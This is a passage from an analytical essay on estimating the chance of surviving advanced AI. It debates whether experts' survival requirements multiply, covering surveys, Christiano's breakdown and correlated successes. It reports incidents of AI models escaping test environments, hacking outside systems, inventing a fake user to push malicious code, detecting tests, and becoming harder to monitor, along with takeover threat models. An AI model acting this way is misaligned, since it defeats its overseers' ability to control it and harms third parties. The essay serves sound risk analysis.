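As an illustration, Soares listed 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture as requirements. Carlsmith replied that people would have some chance of a good outcome even if AI came sooner, and that a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem.

The objection about time matters more now because that item looks likely to fail. Twenty years from Soares's comments is 2041. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. On those figures, humanity has a 25% to 50% chance of getting its 20 years. If the item were necessary, the chance of survival could be no higher than that.

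Soares's account of the danger suggests that "enough time" and "easy alignment" are better treated as one requirement. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the day one team has a sufficiently capable AGI and the day somebody deploys a dangerous one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than every other technical problem in history. What matters, then, is whether the work takes less time than people have. Two years would be enough if the work took eighteen months, but not if it took thirty years.

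A good research culture matters less if alignment is easy. Carlsmith gives some probability to the hypothesis that AI systems simply do what developers train them to do, in which case even careless researchers might succeed. Soares compares such hopes to thinking "maybe my code won't have bugs". His reply is about how likely alignment is to be easy, and doesn't show that a good research culture would still be necessary if it were.

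### Alignment or good governance

In his 2022 post as So8res, Soares conceded that good enough technical solutions might remove the need for good teamwork inside the leading organisation or good global coordination. Some people go further and argue that either alignment or competent world governance would mostly be enough on its own. Governments that could indefinitely stop everyone from building AGI would not have to solve alignment. If researchers had a complete technical solution, they would probably use the first AGI for something most people could accept, even if governments did little.

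The second half of this argument is weaker. The physicists who designed nuclear weapons had little say over their use, and politicians and company bosses may give AI researchers no more. Misuse and coups would also remain possible.

The first half is stronger, and it counts against the necessity of alignment, the only item on every pessimist's list. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo proposes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040 and let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* points out that, of the four strategies Barnett and Scher compare, a worldwide halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Alignment is strictly necessary only if somebody builds superintelligence, or if a good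 outcome has to include the benefits of superintelligence.

A careful list would therefore include the single requirement that either alignment works or nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose the first has a 30% chance and the second a 20% chance, independently of each other. Treating them as two requirements gives 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, while treating them as alternatives gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

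Pessimists can answer that humanity is unlikely to get either fully reliable alignment methods or an international agreement without gaps. With imperfect versions, it may need both. This case seems more realistic, and Lintz's model, in which each pillar can partly make up for the others, describes it better than saying that all the pillars are needed or that any one is enough.

People also disagree about how bad things would be if coordination failed. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. By his estimates, cooperation would greatly reduce the risk but isn't necessary, since even his worst case leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control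 if the current AI race continues. MIRI's research leaders come closest to treating an aggressive policy response as necessary, since they put the chance of extinction above 90% without one.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky says alignment must work on the first critical try. This requirement is necessary almost by definition, because failure on that try kills everyone. Christiano accepts it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses it with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can study small-scale models of alignment failures and try to meet standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet. Developers also keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so no method has to keep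 working through a single jump from weak to superhuman AI.

Christiano also answers the argument that deception will hide later problems. He argues that if researchers solve deception, they can study the problems it was hiding, and that everyone dies anyway if they don't. But he agrees that nothing forces developers to solve alignment before building AGI, and he thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder".

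A pessimistic essay from 2026, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies that a project can include many recoverable mistakes and still allow only one attempt overall. A company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders get one chance to make that company succeed. The means of correcting mistakes can fail too. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

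The computer scientist Boaz Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. He says experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which it is too late. Yudkowsky replied that even if progress is gradual, developers must still move from a situation in which they can learn from failures to one in which "failure kills the observer". Clara Collier, a critic of the book, suspects that the real dispute is whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one chance. In her response to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she claims only that gradual progress might save us.

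Viking 1 gives some support to both sides. One mistake ended the mission, but by then the lander had worked on Mars for six years, thanks to what engineers had learned on Earth. Succeeding on the first critical try therefore belongs on the list of requirements, and the disagreement is about how likely that is. A team that can practise on similar systems might have excellent odds even if it gets only one real attempt.

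Gradual progress also changes when the other requirements must be met. The deadline is the arrival of the first system that could take over, although lists like Soares's can suggest that everything has to be ready when the first AGI appears. Weaker AI can affect when a takeover becomes possible. If it finds and repairs security flaws, a rogue system will need greater abilities to take over, which gives people more time. If it causes chaos or weakens governments, people may have less time.

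### A single decisive act

The pivotal act that Yudkowsky calls for is less clearly necessary. Christiano argues that no single act has to be decisive. He says aligned AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the unexploited opportunities ("free energy") that would otherwise let a rogue AI grow explosively.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates ordinary politics. A company powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could impose any world order it liked, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. If Christiano is right about that probability, and such a policy would be enough to save humanity, then Yudkowsky's estimate of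 the chance of survival must be too low.

Soares replies that partial success may not help. A developer who got 90% of the way to designing a world-saving technology could do many impressive things, but would not be 90% of the way to saving the world. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing the pivotal act with an "AI defense system", which could take many forms but would still require aligned AI capable enough to protect the world from unaligned AI.

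This version is much closer to a true requirement, at least if governments don't halt development. It is also easier to meet than requiring one company to burn the world's GPUs. Weakening a requirement makes it more clearly necessary but also more likely to be met, so a pessimist who defends the weak version as necessary can't use the strong version's low probability when multiplying the odds.

### Assumptions that the lists leave out

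titotal objected that Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would win, and also pointed out that an AI might do things nobody wants without causing extinction.

Bensinger defends that assumption by noting that evolution never selected our brains for science, and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. An AI that could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in mind at once might easily discover whole fields that we can't. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, which far surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He uses "early" AGI to mean systems built within about five years of the first one able to do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science.

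This is good evidence that AI can become far better than people at reasoning, but weaker evidence that an early system would defeat everyone. A Go player doesn't need factories or supplies, and doesn't face opponents with powerful AI of their own. Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control over incredibly powerful unaligned systems. But he expects that before any AI can overwhelm people with tiny machines it has built, other AI systems will have either greatly advanced human technology or killed people in "more boring ways". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, one of which is whether misaligned AI would overthrow humanity.

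Another critic complained that Soares mostly asserts his requirements and gives few mechanisms or counterarguments, so readers can judge them only by how plausible they sound. One requirement is that no government blunders in a way that stops a group from saving the world, and Soares cites the American response to Covid as evidence of incompetence. But the defence department might handle a threat from AI more competently, and the United States has blocked exports of chip-making equipment to China. Soares calls his list a toy model, but a requirement should still be included in the multiplication only if someone has argued that failing to meet it would almost always be fatal.

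There is also an argument that humanity could survive with most of the items unmet. Even if alignment research never grows and produces no surprising insights, AI systems about as capable as people might be easy to align, because they learn human concepts from human writing. Companies might also catch most bad behaviour with fairly simple checks, such as training some AI systems to find flaws in others. Well-behaved systems could then greatly outnumber rogue ones and help contain them.

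This could fail if AI surpasses human abilities before such help arrives, if highly capable systems naturally develop dangerous ambitions, or if a few rogue systems can do more harm than many good ones can prevent. All of these are plausible, but the pessimists need them to be nearly certain. Even Soares said in 2021 that most of his hope for survival came from some surprise he hadn't thought of.

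### What has happened since 2022

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by LessWrong user lc, compares Yudkowsky's essay with later developments. lc still agrees with most of the essay but thinks the past four years fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear after a sharp jump in capabilities. lc argued that no such jump had come by spring 2026, although companies already used AI heavily in their own research. Safety methods therefore only had to carry over from each model to a slightly better one.

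lc considers two other premises weaker too. Yudkowsky thought that a system trained to solve useful problems would readily learn to solve dangerous ones. But companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular tasks, and their systems improve much faster at those than at everything else. This makes it more plausible that AI could help with alignment before it could take over. Yudkowsky also thought humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI. Training the best models now depends on such a large industry that governments could stop it for more than two years if they were serious.

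Other LessWrong users disputed these points. One said that the skills companies train into models most successfully, such as software development, speed up dangerous research, while the models remain poor at the conceptual work that alignment requires. Another answered that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Someone else objected that a halt only delays the danger unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere.

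A system that improves steadily can also become dangerous suddenly. One commenter imagined a system whose abilities start 50 units below the dangerous level and rise by one unit a month. It would pass every safety test for more than four years, and then an ordinary update would make it dangerous. Another commenter said that Anthropic's reports justify less and less confidence that its newest models are aligned.

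Later in 2026, the pessimists gained more evidence that capable systems will pursue their tasks in ways their developers never intended. Kokotajlo describes an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown security flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. But people noticed the failure and could learn from it, as Christiano had expected. Kokotajlo worries more about failures that nobody notices, because a smart misaligned system may hide its goals until it no longer has to. He also thinks developers might have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence, which would take much longer than a few months.

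Christiano has become less confident that progress will stay slow. According to a comment on lc's post, he now gives a 40% chance that the economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Faster progress would leave people less time to learn from failures, so the pessimists could be wrong about which items are necessary and still be right that the danger is very high.

### Correcting the total

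Multiplying the requirements leaves out every future in which some item fails but people survive anyway. The correction is

P(survival) = P(all met) + P(not all met) × P(survival if not all met).

Soares's illustrative figures gave a 22.5% chance of meeting all three conditions. If humanity has a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition isn't met, its overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20, or 38%.

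The 20% is an average over different kinds of failure. The table shows one way to reach it, using Soares's illustrative probabilities, treating the conditions as independent, and inventing the chances of survival after a failure:

| What fails | Chance of this | Survival if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Only the 20 years | 22.5% | 40% | 9.0% |
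| Only easy alignment | 7.5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Only the research culture | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Two or three conditions | 32.5% | 5% | 1.6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **38%** |

The survival figures for a single failure show how necessary each condition is. In this example, easy alignment is close to necessary, while the other two conditions are only helpful. Putting the 40% or the 30% straight into the formula would be a mistake, because more than one condition will often fail.

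The formula also assumes that meeting every condition guarantees survival. Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under the deal he favours. If the same risk remained after all three of Soares's conditions were met, the total would fall from 38% to about 35%.

The correction matters most for long lists. Suppose that a list of fifteen items has a 1% chance of holding in full, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving otherwise. The total chance of survival is 10.9%, and nearly all of it comes from futures in which at least one item fails, so adding a sixteenth item would hardly change it. To put the chance of survival below 10%, as Soares does, a pessimist has to show that it would be below 10% even if something on the list went wrong.

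## Estimating how likely each requirement is to be met

Most of the probabilities in the examples so far were made up to show how the arithmetic works. To get serious estimates, people can survey experts and forecasters, study how current AI systems and their developers behave, or break the question into parts and estimate each one themselves. Surveys measure what informed people believe, but not whether they are right. Evidence about current systems is more reliable, but the requirements concern systems that don't exist yet. One person's breakdown is often the most coherent, but it depends entirely on that person's judgement.

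How much a fact about the present should change an estimate depends on how much more or less likely that fact is if the requirement will eventually be met than if it won't. Suppose someone gives alignment a 50% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 1, and then learns of a failure that is 1.5 times as likely if alignment will eventually fail as if it will succeed. The odds become 1 to 1.5, and the estimate falls to 40%. A failure that is equally likely either way shouldn't change the estimate, however alarming it is.

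| Estimate before | After evidence 1.5 times as likely if the requirement fails | After evidence 3 times as likely if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% |

People who start far apart therefore stay far apart unless the evidence is very strong, even if they agree about what it means.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about several dangers separately. The main question was about catastrophes, meaning events directly caused by AI in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Participants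 answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe on this scale. That 90% includes bad outcomes as well as good ones, because neither a takeover that left people alive nor a permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe. In the same scenario, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

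Other questions come closer to single requirements. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is only loosely related to the danger that a small group seizes power, since countries can lose their democracy without AI and can also regain it. Experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A high chance of such an event doesn't imply a high chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity, since some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first.

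The panel probably expected slower progress than has occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, September 2026). A single early success can't refute a 60% forecast, but it is a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress row of the table. It is much weaker evidence about whether the figures in that row are right.

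A median also hides how uncertain the experts are. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The wording of a question can also make its answers easy to misinterpret. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, respondents to one question had to predict how others would judge AI progress, but the institute presented their answers as ordinary forecasts. It corrected its report after readers noticed.

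The best-known survey of AI researchers is older and covered the pace, nature and effects of AI progress in general, with only a few questions about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about human extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey, with thousands of written responses, in which researchers worried mainly about more immediate social problems. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction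 a 5% chance and still spend more time worrying about other things.

The choice of experts matters at least as much as the wording. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments well, but most attended because they already found those arguments convincing. Their question also covered disempowerment without mass death, which made a high estimate easier to give.

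### Why separate survey answers don't multiply

Surveys that divide the danger into many parts can give absurd totals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged each more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that they put 18 of the 24 above 10%, over about five years.

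If these risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 would be at most

0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.11,

so the world would have at least an 89% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. The study's definition of catastrophe is broad: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. Even so, the LEAP experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031.

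The two groups answered different questions, and harm to privacy may account for part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several of the 24 headings. An expert who has just read a description of a danger is also unlikely to answer 0.5%. A list of requirements has the same weakness. If 24 questions each get a cautious answer of 90% or 95%, the product may depend more on the number of questions than on the actual chance of a good outcome.

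### Christiano's breakdown

One person can avoid much of this overlap by making the parts fit together. In his 2023 estimates, for example, Christiano separated takeover from other ways of ruining the future, giving 22% to takeover and 46% to any irreversible failure. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how he split the 22% further, with 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for the possibility that those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that don't.

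These figures can form a chain of required successes if each is recalculated as a share of the futures that avoid the earlier dangers. For instance, the first systems don't take over in 85% of futures, and 7% of all futures is about 8% of that group, so the second requirement has about a 92% chance of being met.

| Requirement | Chance, given the ones above it |
|---|---|
| The AI systems that humans build don't take over | 85% |
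| The smarter systems that those build don't take over | 92% |
| No other cause, such as war, kills most people | 88% |
| Humanity doesn't ruin its future in some other way | 78% |
| **All four** | **54%** |

None of these probabilities is very low, but together they give humanity only slightly better than even odds of a good outcome. The least certain requirement is also the vaguest. It covers permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, all of which a debate only about alignment would leave out.

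Christiano warned people not to rely on the figures. He said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and that only the 15% was closely related to his own research. He also estimated that AI built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it. Compared with the 15%, this implies that he expected people's efforts to remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

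He has since become much more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later, he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells records that he meant anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

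His "coin flip" for those three years is far above the 22% he once gave for a takeover at any time, but it assumes that development continues as fast as possible. The 22% allowed for whatever precautions he expected people to take. The old 50% figure for a world without any effort may be a closer comparison, although companies can race and still make some effort. So his new estimate doesn't necessarily mean he thinks alignment is harder than he thought in 2023. He may have lost confidence that people will take enough care, or that they will have time to.

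In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. On the same assumption, he put the risk of takeover within that year significantly above 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that its arrival would bring at least a 30% chance of takeover before the year ended. He also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while helping to build their successors.

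Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he sees more than most forecasters do. His change of mind deserves real weight, especially as he used to be a leading critic of the pessimists. But he bases it partly on public events. Someone who lowers an estimate because of those events, and again because Christiano changed his mind, is counting some of the evidence twice.

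### Evidence on alignment

Anthropic has become slightly less confident about its own systems. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company changed the rating because its models had attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The incidents are fairly weak evidence about the models'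 goals, since the models had reason to believe that nothing they attacked was real.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a second user to persuade the person in charge that the code was acceptable. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in October 2026 that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested.

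These events should reduce people's confidence that AI systems will simply do what their developers train them to do. For someone who gave that hypothesis a 50% chance, lowering it to 25% seems reasonable. The events should matter much less to people who already expected such failures, including Christiano and most pessimists. The pessimists' distinctive claim is that alignment methods will fail once systems are too powerful to correct, and we learn little about that from a model that people caught and studied.

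The favourable ratings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are just as limited. The report argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even then. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The risk from this source would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If tests have missed a great deal and the first figure should be 10%, the risk would be 4%. The report says tests could miss problems because models may have hidden abilities, may notice tests more often than researchers realise, or may change suddenly as they get larger.

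More importantly, these ratings cover only present models. Yudkowsky and Christiano would both expect a system that can't yet defeat humanity to pose a low risk of doing so. A "low" rating is therefore almost as likely if alignment will eventually fail as if it will succeed. It should barely change an estimate of the risk from superintelligence, although a "high" rating would have changed it a lot.

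Outsiders can check only part of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions. METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from that source was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers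 have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of what supports it.

The strongest recent evidence against the alignment requirement being met concerns oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

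This trend matters more than any single incident because Christiano's main reply to the pessimists is that researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems, which they can do only if they see those failures. Someone who puts the chance of alignment at 50% might reasonably lower it to about 40% because of this trend. Lowering it further would require evidence that no other method can replace reading a model's reasoning, or that misaligned models are already exploiting the gap in oversight.

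### Evidence on reckless actors

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba are close behind, and the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, trail by some months. So only a few actors can build the most capable systems, but a practically unlimited number can run something nearly as capable soon afterwards.

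The chance that no reckless actor causes a disaster depends more on how far careless developers are behind the leader than on how many of them there are. If a careful company builds the first dangerous system, much less careful people will have one too after about that lag, unless governments act or the companies slow down. Yudkowsky wanted a trustworthy project to be two years ahead of everyone else. Nobody has such a lead, so anyone who considers it necessary should put the chance of meeting this requirement close to zero for now. Those who think a lead of a few months is enough for defences to keep up needn't change their estimates much.

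Theft could eliminate the lag. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. He thinks proper security would take months, perhaps a year, to build, and wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they have it. He admits that few people share this view. If intruders with little skill can get that far, a determined state can surely get further. This should lower an estimate for secrecy more than any of the evidence on alignment should lower an estimate for alignment, and a drop from 50% to 25% seems modest.

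In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave seven developers poor grades in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The grades are well over a year old and reflect the institute's idea of good practice, so they are weak evidence about how safe any one company is. But they show that the companies differ a great deal, and when many actors must all be careful, the worst grade is more important than the average.

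Careful companies also make mistakes. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the filters had been missing from these chats for eleven months. Nothing in the report suggests that a contractor tried to build a weapon, and the public knows about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it. Still, anyone who thought a leading developer had a 99.9% chance of keeping its safeguards in place on each occasion should now lower that estimate. A catastrophe is much less likely than a lapse on each occasion, because would-be attackers never encounter most lapses.

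Developers have shown some restraint too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI publishes unflattering ratings of its products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated its newest model "High" for the ability to improve AI, though it released the model anyway. Such openness is good evidence about the companies that practise it, but it shouldn't much raise our estimate of the chance that every capable developer will be careful, because the developers who publish least are the ones whose care is most in doubt.

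### Evidence on misuse

An AI's usefulness to an attacker is easier to measure than its goals. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. InfoQ reports that in tests with experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working attacks on them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind.

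Whether these abilities reach attackers depends on safeguards, which tests show can work but can also easily be missing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent check of OpenAI's model before its November release. SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time, as did versions with the full set of safeguards. Outside testing caught a weakness, which is a good sign for developers who allow it.

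Safeguards of this kind do little for open-weight models, because users can remove them. Moonshot therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot made the model available for download in November.

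The result suggests that general ability restores much of the skill, even when developers leave the obviously relevant material out of training. However, this was only one company's attempt, so it doesn't show the limits of the method, and scoring 81% on a test isn't the same as carrying out a successful attack. Anyone who relied on such filtering to stop misuse of open models should still become considerably more doubtful. There is less reason to doubt that defenders will have better AI than attackers, since the strongest models remain under their developers' control for some months first.

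Forecasters have estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk of biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material, the 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4%.

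If these annual risks stayed constant for twenty years, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic would be about 74% without the safeguards and 92% with them. A forecaster could use the difference as a first estimate of how much good policy helps. Neither number is the chance of meeting the misuse requirement, because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive, and the forecast doesn't estimate how much less likely an attack that threatened everyone would be.

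## Combining the estimates when successes are correlated

The main reply to the pessimists is that multiplying the separate probabilities of meeting each requirement underestimates the chance of meeting them all if the same conditions make each success more likely. For example, a world that solves alignment probably has capable researchers, careful companies and alert governments, so it is also more likely than most to prevent misuse and restrain reckless actors.

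Soares raised this objection to his own argument in his 2022 post as So8res. He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy and expected readers to accuse him of the same mistake in reverse. He agreed that his requirements are correlated and that the chance of survival is "greater than the product of the probability of solving each individual challenge". He and his critics disagree about whether correcting for this leaves much hope.

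### How far correlation can move the total

Suppose there are five requirements, each with a 60% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.6⁵ = 0.078,

or 7.8%. If they always hold or fail together, the chance is 60%, which is the highest it can be. It can also be zero. Each requirement fails in 40% of possible worlds, so five failures could easily be spread out so that every world contains at least one.

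The same five estimates are consistent with any total from 0 to 60%, so a forecaster also has to say what connects the requirements. One way is to name a *common factor*, an underlying variable that makes several requirements succeed or fail together. Suppose that half of the worlds we might be living in are competent and half are not. Each requirement has a 90% chance in a competent world and a 30% chance in an incompetent one, and within each kind of world the requirements are independent. Each requirement still has a 60% chance on average, but the chance that all five hold is now

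0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.296,

or about 30%, nearly four times the figure for independent requirements. Almost all of it comes from the competent worlds.

The product rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each success. Meeting one requirement raises the chance that the world is competent from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of meeting the next requirement from 60% to 75%. With further updates, the five figures to multiply are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. A forecaster who uses 60% every time underestimates the last four. This forecast of survival makes the same mistake that Soares found in forecasts of catastrophe.

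The correction applies only to estimates that don't already account for correlation. If a forecaster gives each requirement a 60% chance assuming the earlier ones hold, then 7.8% is the right total however strongly the requirements are correlated. Raising it because of correlation would count the correlation twice.

### When longer lists stop mattering

The length of the list also matters less when the common factor is strong. The table gives the chance that every requirement holds if half of possible worlds are competent and each requirement has a 60% chance on average.

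| Chance of meeting each requirement in competent and other worlds | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% (independent) | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 70% and 50% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 80% and 40% | 17% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 90% and 30% | 30% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% and 21% | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| 100% and 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If two scenarios are equally likely, and each requirement independently has a 90% chance of being met in one and a 30% chance in the other, adding a sixth requirement lowers the chance of meeting them all only from 30% to 27%. If the requirements were fully independent, each with a 60% chance, the chance of meeting them all would fall from 7.8% to 4.7%, a drop of two-fifths.

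Soares says that however many more problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. The bottom row of the table shows such a floor at 50%, because half of the worlds are competent and those worlds always succeed. But the floor holds only if competent worlds are almost certain to meet every requirement. If they have a 90% chance of meeting each one, every new requirement removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of success, and with twenty requirements that chance is 6%.

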